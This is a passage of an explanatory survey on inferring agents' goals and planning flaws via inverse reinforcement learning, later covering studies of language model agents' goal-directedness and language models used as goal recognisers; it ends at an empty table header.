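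With all the measurements, the share of treatment decisions that the model matched also rose from 63% to 89% once it could make these adjustments. This is weaker evidence, because the method fits up to 120 numbers to each patient's stay and, with enough freedom, could reproduce any sequence of treatments. Benac and colleagues point this out, and therefore look for the smallest adjustment.

The method cannot recover the missing facts or confirm that there were any. If a doctor habitually gives fluids too late, the method will attribute the habit to information that the doctor had and the record lacks. It is useful when the observer has an independent reason to trust the agent's judgment more than its own data. A robot watching a pedestrian often has such a reason, because the person can see the floor in front of them and an unexplained detour may indicate a hazard there.

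## Inferring the planner together with the intent

A robot that slows down because its model of a pedestrian is failing still has the wrong model. To correct it, the robot could infer both the pedestrian's planner and their intent from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both, however much of it the observer sees. Any method that infers a planner therefore has to add an assumption.

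### Five explanations of one walk

Armstrong and Mindermann treat a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy π, an action for every situation. They suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. The observer then looks for a planner and a reward that fit together:

p(R) = π

Every reward function passes this test, because some planner ignores its input and always returns π.

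Take Alice, who set off for the vegetarian café and gave in at the donut store on the way. Suppose her policy covers only those two situations. All of these explanations fit it perfectly:

| Her planner | Her reward | What a robot should do for her |
|---|---|---|
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | 24 for the café, 10 for a donut | Steer her past the donut store |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Leave her alone |
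| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each thing she does, 0 for anything else | Make her do something else |
| Ignores rewards and always acts as Alice does | 0 for everything | Anything, since nothing matters to her |
| Acts as a naive hyperbolic discounter would if every reward had the opposite sign | −24 for the café, −10 for a donut | Keep her away from both |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three explanations in the middle degenerate. The last row can be constructed for any planner and reward. If p and R explain the behaviour, so do −R and a planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p does, because the two minus signs cancel.

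Watching the agent in more environments can remove much of the ordinary ambiguity about a reward, but it does not help here, because each row can be extended to any number of new situations.

A robot that has to act on such evidence risks a large loss, because for any reward function R, the person's behaviour rules out neither R nor −R. Suppose that under R the best policy would earn V, the worst would earn W and the robot's own would earn v. If the person's reward is R, the robot falls short by V − v. If it is −R, the worst policy becomes the best one and the robot falls short by v − W. These two losses add up to V − W, the largest loss possible under either reward, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Whatever the robot does, it therefore cannot rule out a loss of that size.

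### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. If a program generates a planner and reward that fit Alice's behavior, adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives her policy. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does. The shortest program for a degenerate explanation is therefore never much longer than the one for the simplest explanation that fits.

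Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the reasonable explanation is longer. They argue that it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, seeing an irrelevant number affected how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planner would have to include how much of each price came from this bias. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. The account would need an answer to each of these questions, which makes the program longer.

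The explanation with every sign reversed is a problem even if the conjecture is false. Reversing the signs adds a few symbols to a program, and reversing them again removes them, so which version is shorter depends on the programming language. A strict preference for simplicity halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a ten-bit difference in length would make the shorter version about a thousand times more probable. The choice of language would then determine whether the observer concludes that Alice likes cafés.

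Armstrong and Mindermann also sketch a proof that penalising slow programs as well as long ones leaves the problem in place.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof covers an observer that has only behaviour and a general preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann think that adding some more specific assumptions, with enough data, might be enough to infer the intent. They call these normative assumptions. They are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and nobody could learn them from behaviour alone. People evidently share some of them, because they often agree about what another person wants.

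An observer might also look inside the agent. In one of the paper's examples, a poker player with a full house calls against an opponent who has been betting confidently. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and in this hand those two rewards are exact opposites. Suppose she is a program whose code the observer can read. She wants the money if the code estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, and she wants him to win if it estimates the chance from his manner and calls when it is below one half. The observer still has to trust that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents it, and would have the same problem with whatever serves as variables in a human brain.

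The methods that follow don't look inside the agent. They restrict the possible planners, the possible rewards or both.

### Learning what a person believes about the controls

One way to restrict the planner is to assume that the agent plans well but has false beliefs about what its actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use the maximum-entropy planner, but compute its values from the dynamics the person believes in:

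Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here T(s′ | s, a) is the probability the person assigns to reaching s′ after taking action a in situation s, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. The observer knows the real dynamics but has to infer T. It adjusts T and Q together to make the person's actions as likely as possible, with a penalty when T and Q violate this equation.

The observer can find T because it first watches tasks in which it knows the reward. Suppose someone in a corridor presses a button marked "left". They may want to go left, or they may want to go right and wrongly believe the buttons are swapped. If the observer knows the prize is on the right, the press is evidence of the false belief. The observer can then use that belief to interpret later presses when it does not know where the prize is.

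One known task is not enough to infer what the person believes each press does, because the observer could explain any press by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the prize. With several prizes in different places, a single set of beliefs has to explain the presses aimed at all of them, which rules out most such explanations. Reddy and colleagues can also require that the person expects only outcomes that some action could really produce.

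They tested this on a simulated person who was wrong about what each of four buttons did on a grid of 49 squares. An observer that assumed the person understood the buttons could not learn the rewards. A second observer first learned the person's beliefs from tasks with known targets, then inferred accurate rewards on new tasks. A third, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the second, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

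Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. In each condition they made five attempts at each of nine landing sites. The observer compared 100 versions of the game's physics and found that a slower game than the real one best explained how people played. A program then used that slower version to help them. For every key press, it estimated where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there in the real game.

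With this help, people landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

This is better evidence that the assistance works than that the inferred beliefs are right. The assistance reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might help people whatever they believe about the physics, and the study did not test slowing the craft alone. Someone who understands the game perfectly but reacts slowly might also play as though the game were slower. Reddy and colleagues raise the related possibility that people know the real dynamics but find them too demanding to plan with. Which explanation is true may not matter for a program that steers the craft, but it would matter for teaching someone to fly.

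### Learning how long an agent searches

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed the distribution of search budgets in advance. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas infer that distribution for each agent or group of agents, much as Tian and colleagues inferred how deeply each merging driver reasoned. The likelihood of an action is a sum over the budgets b that the agent might have used:

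P(a | s) = Σ P(b | agent) × P(a | s, reward, b)

The method uses planners that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. One run up to the largest budget therefore also gives the answer for every smaller budget, so the observer can sum over all budgets without running the assumed planner separately for each.

An observer can infer an agent's planning budget from how its choices change as the search gets harder. For example, an agent might head for an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, it might go to the blue star because the route to the orange one, though just as short, takes more searching to discover. A Boltzmann model with one β cannot explain the switch, because its predictions depend only on the value of each option, not on how hard that value is to work out. A model with a limited planning budget can explain it with the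 same preferences in both mazes.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on mazes, chess and a colour game. For mazes and chess, the table shows how often each observer predicted the agent's next move. For the colour game, it shows how often the observer identified the colour the speaker meant.

| Task | What the budget counts | Inferred budget | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes with five exits, simulated agents | Steps of look-ahead | 44% | 20% (inferred β) |
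| Describing a colour, people grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 84.0% | 83.9% (inferred β) |
| Describing a colour, rounds grouped by difficulty | Rounds of reasoning about the listener | 82.7% | 83.5% (inferred β) |
| Chess, people grouped by rating | Positions examined | 44.2% | 43.8% (inferred tendency to explore) |

The large gain in the mazes comes from agents that follow the observer's model exactly. The observer recovered their budgets almost perfectly, so Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the rewards it inferred. If they are right, the observer learned the planner better than the intent. But these agents choose partly at random, so even an observer with the right rewards would have mispredicted some of their moves.

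The colour game is the most relevant test because it involves real people and the researchers knew what each of them meant. A speaker sees three colours and has to describe one of them to a listener. Someone who would normally call a colour purple may call it blue if one of the other two is a better example of purple. Over nearly 47,000 rounds, allowing for this kind of reasoning hardly changed how often the observer picked the right colour. An observer that took every description literally was right 83.3% of the time. It already saw all three colours along with the description, which left little room to improve. Judging by the inferred budgets, the least successful players appeared to describe colours literally, while better ones sometimes thought about what the listener would conclude.

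The chess test assumes that every player is trying to win, so it provides little evidence about inferring an unknown goal. The researchers used about 6 million moves to learn how good each position is, then inferred players' budgets from another 75,000. The budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time for each move. Extra time lets a player search further, so this supports the idea that the budget measures search.

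### Learning what a driver overlooks

The attention model that Banerjee and colleagues tested on the driver who overlooks ice has the same structure, with a sum over what the driver might have noticed in place of a sum over budgets. At the start of a trip, the driver forms a simplified picture C that contains only some of the objects in the scene:

P(C) ∝ exp( V(C) − number of objects in C + Σ λᵢ φᵢ(C) )

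V(C) is the reward the driver would really earn by following the best plan for a scene with only those objects. Each φᵢ measures a feature of the picture, such as how many traffic cones it includes, and the weight λᵢ is the driver's bias towards noticing that feature. The observer looks for the weights that make the driver's route most likely.

An observer can infer a weight only if the weight changes what the driver notices. Suppose the driver would lose 20 points on average by overlooking a certain parked car. The odds that the driver notices the car are then exp(20 − 1 + λ), where λ is the weight. The driver notices it on more than 99.9% of trips whether λ is 0 or −10, so in practice an observer could not tell those two drivers apart, however many trips it watched. If the driver would lose only 2 points by overlooking a cone, the driver notices it on 73% of trips when λ = 0 and almost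 never when λ = −10. This is why the observer recovered the bias about cones better than the one about parked cars.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic, and chose ten scenes in which a car had to merge, yield or change lanes. The other vehicles followed their recorded paths. The driver was a program that had learned to drive in a simulator, and they modeled inattention by hiding all but one of the other vehicles from it. They created 215 such drivers with different biases, based on where the other vehicle was, which way it was heading and whether it was getting closer.

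Eighty runs of nine seconds each, the 12 minutes of driving mentioned earlier, were enough to recover these biases reliably. The experiment is easier than watching a real driver. The driver notices exactly one vehicle and never looks again, so in a scene with 15 vehicles the observer has to consider only 15 possibilities for what the driver noticed. If the driver could notice any combination of vehicles, there would be 32,768. The observer also knows the driver's rewards, and Banerjee and colleagues leave inferring rewards and biases together to later work.

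### Learning the whole planner from many tasks

Each of these methods depends on someone choosing the right kind of limitation in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before it is due, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. An observer that instead assumes steep discounting may conclude that the student enjoys late nights of writing, and a program designed to help might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

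Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They represented it as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. If the observer knows the rewards, it can adjust the network until the policies match what the agent did. Once it has a trained network, it can hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards instead.

One way past Armstrong and Mindermann's result starts by assuming that the agent plans in the same way on all similar tasks. The agent's behavior would still fit an explanation in which every reward has the opposite sign and the agent minimizes reward, so the observer needs one of two further assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the agent's rewards on some of the tasks. The observer learns the planner from those tasks and uses it to infer the rewards on the rest. The second is that the agent is close to optimal. The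 observer trains a neural network to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent's behavior.

They tested both on 8,000 small grid worlds per run. The agents were optimal, short-sighted, naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, or too confident or not confident enough that their moves would succeed. Each of the six came in two versions, with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum and averaged over the six agents in each version:

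| Observer | Agents without noise | Agents with noise | All agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to imitate an optimal agent | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Network learned from tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Network learned by assuming near-optimality | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner in place of a network, no biases learned | 96% | 48% | 72% |
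| Network learned with neither further assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Learning the planner improved results on average, but mainly by avoiding a bad guess about noise. For agents without noise, the learned networks did no better than a network based on the assumption that the agent was optimal. The exact planner outperformed all of these networks on those agents, even though five of the six had a bias it did not model. A neural network only approximates planning, and these results suggest that the approximation error outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Shah and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and expect this to change as such networks improve.

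The exact planner failed badly with some noisy agents. The experiments do not include an exact planner that allows for Boltzmann noise, which would have been the natural comparison for the learned networks.

The bottom row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. Without either of the further assumptions, the observer predicted behaviour better than any other observer, but the rewards it inferred were worth almost nothing to a robot. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions. The exact planner predicted 26% but inferred rewards worth 98% of the maximum. Several actions are often equally good in these grids, which lowers all the prediction scores. Choosing between the two by prediction accuracy would have favoured the one whose inferred rewards were almost worthless.

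### Replacing the planner with a limit on its mistakes

Instead of learning how an agent plans, an observer could assume only that its mistakes are not too costly. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, give each agent k a limit εₖ on how much reward its behaviour loses compared with the best possible behaviour. The observer keeps every reward function that respects all the limits:

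best possible reward under R − reward of agent k under R ≤ εₖ, for every k

At the fork, the short-sighted agent turns left for a prize worth 1 on 73% of its trips, and the prize on the right is worth 0.81θ after discounting. If θ is 4, the agent loses 0.73 × (3.24 − 1), or about 1.64 per trip. An observer that knows the agent loses at most this much concludes that θ is at most 4. Suppose a second agent with the same tastes always turns right, and the observer knows that this agent loses at most 0.2 per trip. Then 1 − 0.81θ is at most 0.2, so θ is at least 0.99. The resulting range, from 0.99 to 4, is wide but contains the true value, whereas the Boltzmann observer was nearly certain of a wrong one.

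The guarantee holds only if the limits are correct. If the observer had believed that the short-sighted agent loses at most 0.5 per trip, it would have concluded that θ is at most 2.08 and excluded the true value. The limits are also in units of the reward that the observer is trying to infer, so knowing them seems to require already knowing a good deal about that reward. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and tightening them while checking how well the results perform.

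Each new agent can only narrow the set of possible rewards. The researchers prove that if some mixture of the observed agents comes close to the truly best behaviour, that behaviour will look nearly optimal under every remaining reward. They also prove that this can hold even when no agent is nearly optimal. Roughly, it is enough that every badly wrong reward would make at least one agent exceed its limit, which requires that agent's limit to be nearly exact.

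Some useless rewards always remain in the set. A constant reward satisfies every limit, because it makes all behaviour equally good and so no agent loses anything. The method therefore needs a further rule to choose from the set. Kim and colleagues pick the reward that most favours the observed agents over a policy known to be bad.

In their main experiment, agents crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, and each agent knew about only one portal. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour fell short under the inferred reward. With one agent, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for a maximum-entropy observer. With twenty agents, it fell to 0.043 for their method but was still 0.550 for the maximum-entropy observer, which had learned to reward the detours that most agents took. However, that observer's rationality coefficient was fixed at 1, so the test does not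 show how well it would have done if it had inferred the coefficient.

They also applied the method to a small language model that had to choose arithmetic tools. Each of five demonstrators knew how to use one tool and made useless calls to the others. The learned scores ranked a correct answer above one with a single mistake 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. A maximum-entropy observer averaged 32%, below the 50% that constant scores would achieve.

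### Agents that are still learning

The planners discussed so far don't change while the observer watches. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still finding out what it likes, such as someone who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. The observer sees which films the person watches but not how much they enjoy them. How much the observer can learn depends on how the person chooses films.

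The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is no-regret learning, which means that the person's average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by predicting that the person most likes whatever they chose last. The observer's total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1.

No method is guaranteed to learn more than that. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 and comedies are worth either 0.9 or 0.1. A person who watches only thrillers has no regret in either case, and the observer sees the same behavior. Any value the observer gives to comedies will be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases, and watching the person choose more thrillers will not reduce the error.

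The observer can learn more if the person makes Boltzmann choices based on estimates that approach the true values. Even after finishing learning, such a person sometimes watches less enjoyable films, and the observer can infer how much worse those films are from how often the person chooses them. The paper proves that an observer can recover the values by counting past choices if it knows β and the sum of all the values.

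For example, suppose thrillers, comedies and dramas are worth 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1. Someone who knows these values will choose them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If the person picked their first 100 films at random and the next 900 at those rates, an observer who estimates the gaps in value from the logarithms of the ratios between the counts would get 0.91 and 0.80, instead of 1. The effect of the early mistakes fades slowly, and after 10,000 films the estimates are 0.99 and 0.98. As the robustness theorems imply, a wrong β would rescale the gaps without changing the ranking.

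### What each method costs

| What the observer learns | What it has to assume | Data in the tests | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the controls | Known rewards on several tasks, and good planning given the beliefs | 1,000 demonstrations per simulated task, or 45 landings per person | Trains small neural networks |
| Search budget | The search algorithm | Nearly 47,000 descriptions of colours, or about 6 million chess moves | All budgets for the price of the largest |
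| Attention | Known rewards and a list of possible biases | 12 minutes of driving | An hour on a graphics processor for ten scenes, then 3.5 minutes per driver on a laptop |
| The whole planner | One planner for all tasks, with either some known rewards or near-optimality | Complete policies for 8,000 grids | Trains a neural network that plans |
| A set of possible rewards | A limit on each agent's losses | 100 paths for each of up to 20 agents | A linear program with 2,400 variables |
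| The values of a learning agent | β, and estimates that approach the truth | Enough choices to outweigh the early ones | Counting |

The methods that need the least data about an individual generally assume the most about the planner. Twelve minutes of driving is enough when three numbers describe everything unusual about the driver. A network that could represent almost any planner needed thousands of complete policies, each specifying the agent's action in every square of a grid, and nobody could collect that from a person. Shah and colleagues note that their algorithms also work with ordinary paths, but their experiments do not show how many paths they would need.

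Computation is a smaller obstacle, except where the number of possibilities multiplies, as it does when a driver can notice any combination of vehicles. The attention study also requires training the driving program first, which the table doesn't include. Training takes up to a day on one graphics processor, but the same program can then be used for every later driver.

Known rewards are probably the most valuable information an observer can have. They let Reddy and colleagues distinguish a false belief from an unusual goal, and in Shah and colleagues' tests they gave slightly better results than assuming near-optimality. They are also easier to get than a correct theory of human planning, because a researcher can ask someone to land at a marked spot or drive to a given address and watch how they do it.

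What the observer learns this way is useful only if the person plans the same way when nobody has set the goal. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people may have different habits for different tasks. For example, a driver who overlooks cones on a familiar commute may watch for every cone when driving a rented van.

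## Language model agents as the observed and as the observer

A person's planning habits may change from one task to the next, and a language model agent's may change even more. Such an agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of the situation, usually writes out some reasoning, and then names an action. An observer who can design test environments can in theory identify an agent's goal from its behaviour, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, always maximises its reward and generalises perfectly. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider these assumptions unlikely to hold for language models.

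In one test, Arghal and colleagues told GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model that OpenAI released in 2025, to walk across a grid to a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door. The agent still picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key 67% of the time. A Boltzmann observer would infer that the agent wants keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect instead that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress the association. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies that the agent's moves alone can't show whether it has a weak desire for keys or a flaw in its planning.

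Larger models also make mistakes that don't look like random noise. When fog hid the squares it had not yet seen, GPT-5.1-Thinking retraced its steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already found. Its reasoning dealt mostly with the next step and ignored earlier ones. That model is about a year old, and newer ones may not have this weakness.

### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent with a wrong picture of the grid can move sensibly toward its goal and still look lost. Arghal and colleagues tried to read GPT-OSS-20B's picture of the grid from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They recorded the activations just before the model began to reason, then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to predict from them what each square contained. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its maps placed the agent and the goal within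 two squares of their real positions on average, but showed walls poorly.

At each step, the researchers worked out the best moves on the real map and on the decoded one. The table gives averages over grids from 7 to 15 squares wide.

| Wall density | Moves optimal on the real map | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the real map that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
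| 0 (open) | 100.0% | 94.6% | – |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1 (maze without loops) | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the agent's apparent mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the agent's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness. An observer who accepted this would stop treating those moves as evidence of a different goal.

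However, the decoded map does not explain the agent's behaviour better than the real map overall. Across grid sizes, 86.9% of moves were optimal on the real map and 82.5% on the decoded one, so more moves changed from optimal to suboptimal on the decoded map than the other way round. One reason may be that the researchers placed the agent and the goal each on its single most probable square. When they considered several candidate squares, more moves counted as optimal than on the real map, but extra candidates also make it easier for a move to count as optimal.

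The researchers trained the probe to reproduce the real grid, so some errors in the decoded map may come from the probe rather than the agent. It is also unclear whether the agent uses this map, because editing the activations that the probe reads, one layer at a time, did not change the agent's moves.

Arghal and colleagues told the agent its goal, so they did not test whether the decoded map helps an observer infer an unknown goal. To test this, someone could give the agent one of several goals and compare an observer that plans on the real map with one that plans on the decoded map.

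### The belief-action gap

An agent can also have the right information and still move badly. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, published in October, describe three cases in which GPT-OSS-20B walked into a wall. When the researchers asked separately, the model correctly answered that the way was blocked. To measure such inconsistency, they define the belief-action gap as

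R = expected value of the best single move − expected value of the move the agent made

where both expectations use a probe's estimate of what the agent believes. Suppose the probe gives an 80% probability that the agent believes it is in square A and 20% that it believes it is in square B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while moving left is worth 1 from A and 3 from B. Up is then worth 1.6 on average and left 1.4, so an agent that moves left has a gap of 0.2.

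Over 3,194 decisions on one grid with a key and a locked door, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. The decoded beliefs about the grid became less precise after reasoning, so greater precision does not explain the smaller gap.

These numbers are of little use for inferring an unknown goal. To calculate the gap, Okcu and colleagues first infer each square's value to the agent from the agent's own moves, using a one-step Boltzmann model. If that model is wrong, the values already contain its error. They also fitted the values separately for moves made with and without reasoning, so the two averages are not on exactly the same scale.

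The Boltzmann model's fit is more relevant to goal inference. In states it had not seen, the model predicted 45.2% of the moves made after reasoning. In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of moves when trained on the agent's moves and 96.0% when trained on optimal moves. Choosing moves by the values learned from the agent gave an optimal move only 36.9% of the time, compared with 99.2% for the values learned from optimal moves. A robot that treated the values learned from the agent as the agent's goal would often help it in the wrong direction.

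This does not prove that the Boltzmann assumption is the cause. A program that always chooses the same one of several equally good moves is easier to predict than a language model that samples its answers. The method also used 8,640 numbers to describe each state, while the main grid had only 142 states, so it could easily have learned accidental patterns.

Okcu and colleagues also found that a single sentence can change a move. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched every time when it had given the move it would otherwise have made a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. If stray sentences in the model's own reasoning have similar effects, some moves will reflect those sentences more than the goal.

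### Inferring a language model's preferences and planning together

An observer can allow for some of these failings by inferring them along with the preferences. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried this in October with three current open models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played three games against a scripted partner. The observer had to infer how much the model cared about its own earnings, its partner's earnings, equality and the environment. It assumed the following planner:

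P(a | s) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_full(a | s) + ω × P_one(a | s)] + ε / (number of actions)

P_full is the choice rule of a Boltzmann agent that plans to the end of the game, with discounting. P_one is the choice rule of an agent that considers only the current round. The observer infers how often the model plans only one round ahead (ω) and how often it picks at random (ε). It also infers the discount factor, the model's tendency to repeat its previous action, and β.

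One of the games shows why the planning horizon matters. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to that player and gives 0.8 to the partner, and the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. By contributing an extra token, the agent loses 0.6 tokens now but gains 0.8 in the next round. A selfish agent that plans ahead will therefore contribute, while one that considers only the current round will keep the token. An observer who assumes full planning can't explain keeping the token by selfishness. In versions of the game where contributions harm the environment, the observer may conclude that the agent is an environmentalist.

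The joint model predicted unseen choices better than versions that assumed optimal planning. A model fitted to one game still had some predictive value for the others. Preferences estimated from 15 simpler choice tasks did not consistently predict how the language models played.

The researchers also gave the language models written personas with particular priorities. The inferred preferences broadly, but not completely, matched those priorities. A mismatch could mean either that the inference was wrong or that the language model did not follow its instructions, so personas are a weaker check than a known reward.

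### How far past behaviour limits what an agent will do

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new setting, because its choice also depends on its beliefs about cause and effect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much past behaviour can reveal. They assume that the agent always chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under its own model of the world. They also assume grounding, which means that this model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the setting where the agent was observed. The observer sees those results, including the agent's utility, but doesn't know the model.

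Now suppose someone fixes a variable Z, which used to vary, at the value z. For cases in which Z would have been z anyway, the agent's expectations must match the record. For the rest, it could expect anything. If each outcome is simply a success or a failure, and the agent has no further information about the case, the observer can rule out decision d\* when some other decision d satisfies

P_d(z and success) > P_d\*(z and success) + 1 − P_d\*(z)

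The left side is the lowest success rate the agent could expect from d, and the right side is the highest it could expect from d\*. Bellot and colleagues prove that if no pair of decisions passes this test, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have good blood pressure. For these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI then meets patients who take a second drug that gives all of them good blood pressure. It might believe that patients who need the drug for good blood pressure respond differently, so it could expect treatment 1 to work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Since these ranges overlap, it might choose either, even though treatment 1 may seem the obvious choice.

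The observer could make a prediction if good blood pressure had been more common. If a share p of the original patients had it, the AI would expect treatment 1 to work for at least p of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most p/2 + 1 − p. The first number is larger when p is more than two-thirds. If p is 90%, for example, the AI would expect treatment 1 to work for at least 90% of the new patients and treatment 0 for at most 55%, so the observer can rule out treatment 0.

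The same uncertainty affects goal inference. In the original example, an AI that gives the new patients treatment 0 and one that gives them treatment 1 may equally want the patients to recover. An observer who assumes the AI shares the observer's beliefs about the drug could wrongly infer that the AI has some other goal.

Watching the agent in more settings can narrow the ranges. But if the agent knows only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out from its past behaviour. The same is true if the observer has no idea how the utility it measures relates to what the agent pursues. Bellot and colleagues also show that the ranges widen if the agent's beliefs about the known setting are slightly wrong. This may matter for language models, since the maps Arghal and colleagues decoded from a model were inaccurate even though the model could see the whole grid.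 Bellot and colleagues did not test their bounds on a language model.

### Language models that supply the hypotheses and likelihoods

When a language model is the observer, nobody has to list the possible goals by hand. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system called LAIP, in which a language model proposes hypotheses about what the agent prefers. Before each action, the model estimates how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. After the agent acts, the program uses these estimates to update the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule.

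In the main test of LAIP, an agent moves between rooms to choose a restaurant. It walks past an open Chinese restaurant towards a Japanese one, finds it closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. This suggests that it likes Japanese food best and Chinese second. With GPT-4o, LAIP gave this hypothesis a probability of 48.4%, compared with 1.2% when GPT-4o answered directly. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the agent turned back anyway, LAIP gave the hypothesis only 0.3%. It gave a combined 41.8% to three others, including one that the agent chooses at random. The random-choice hypothesis describes how the agent plans more than what it prefers, so a list of hypotheses written by a language model can include alternative planners even if nobody asked for them.

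The researchers scripted these walks, so no planner produced them. In a second study, they used ten walks and compared LAIP with a Bayesian observer that assumes the agent takes the most efficient route to its favourite restaurant, apart from a random move 1% of the time. When LAIP used GPT-4o, its results correlated with the Bayesian observer's at 0.94. This suggests that GPT-4o assumes much the same planner as the Bayesian observer, but it is not evidence that either would be right about an agent that plans differently.

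In one small test, the observed agent made its own choices. Gemma 2, an older Google model, played an office worker who likes Thai and Indian food but often has to eat something else because of illness or a lack of options. After four meals, LAIP with GPT-4o assigned a 37.1% probability to the worker's true preferences, compared with 4.7% for GPT-4o alone, which mostly inferred a taste for plain food. The observer did well on choices made by a different language model, but the test covered only one scenario and did not vary how the worker planned.

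LAIP was less accurate when the person it observed had a false belief. On false-belief questions about people searching a flat for objects, LAIP with GPT-4 got 46.6% right. Humans got 76.7% right, and an earlier system that combined inverse planning with a specially trained language model got 68.0%.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash write a program describing the environment and the agent's possible goals and beliefs. An extension of SIPS then did the inference with an explicit Boltzmann rule. They scored the system by how closely it matched people's judgments, so it could do well while sharing people's mistakes. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that uses a language model both to predict what a person would do under each goal and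 to judge how well the predictions match what the person did, so the assumed planner is entirely inside the language model.

### Language models as goal recognisers

*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the kind of benchmark problems used for planning-based recognisers. Each model received the rules of the world, the starting state, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, with no training or worked examples. It had to score every goal and name the most likely one, or several if they tied. The table compares four models with Pereira and colleagues' landmark recogniser on four kinds of problem, with about 14 candidate goals on average. The first figure is how often the true goal was among those named. The figure in brackets also penalises a recogniser for naming several goals.

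| Recogniser | 10% of actions seen | 50% seen | All seen |
|---|---|---|---|
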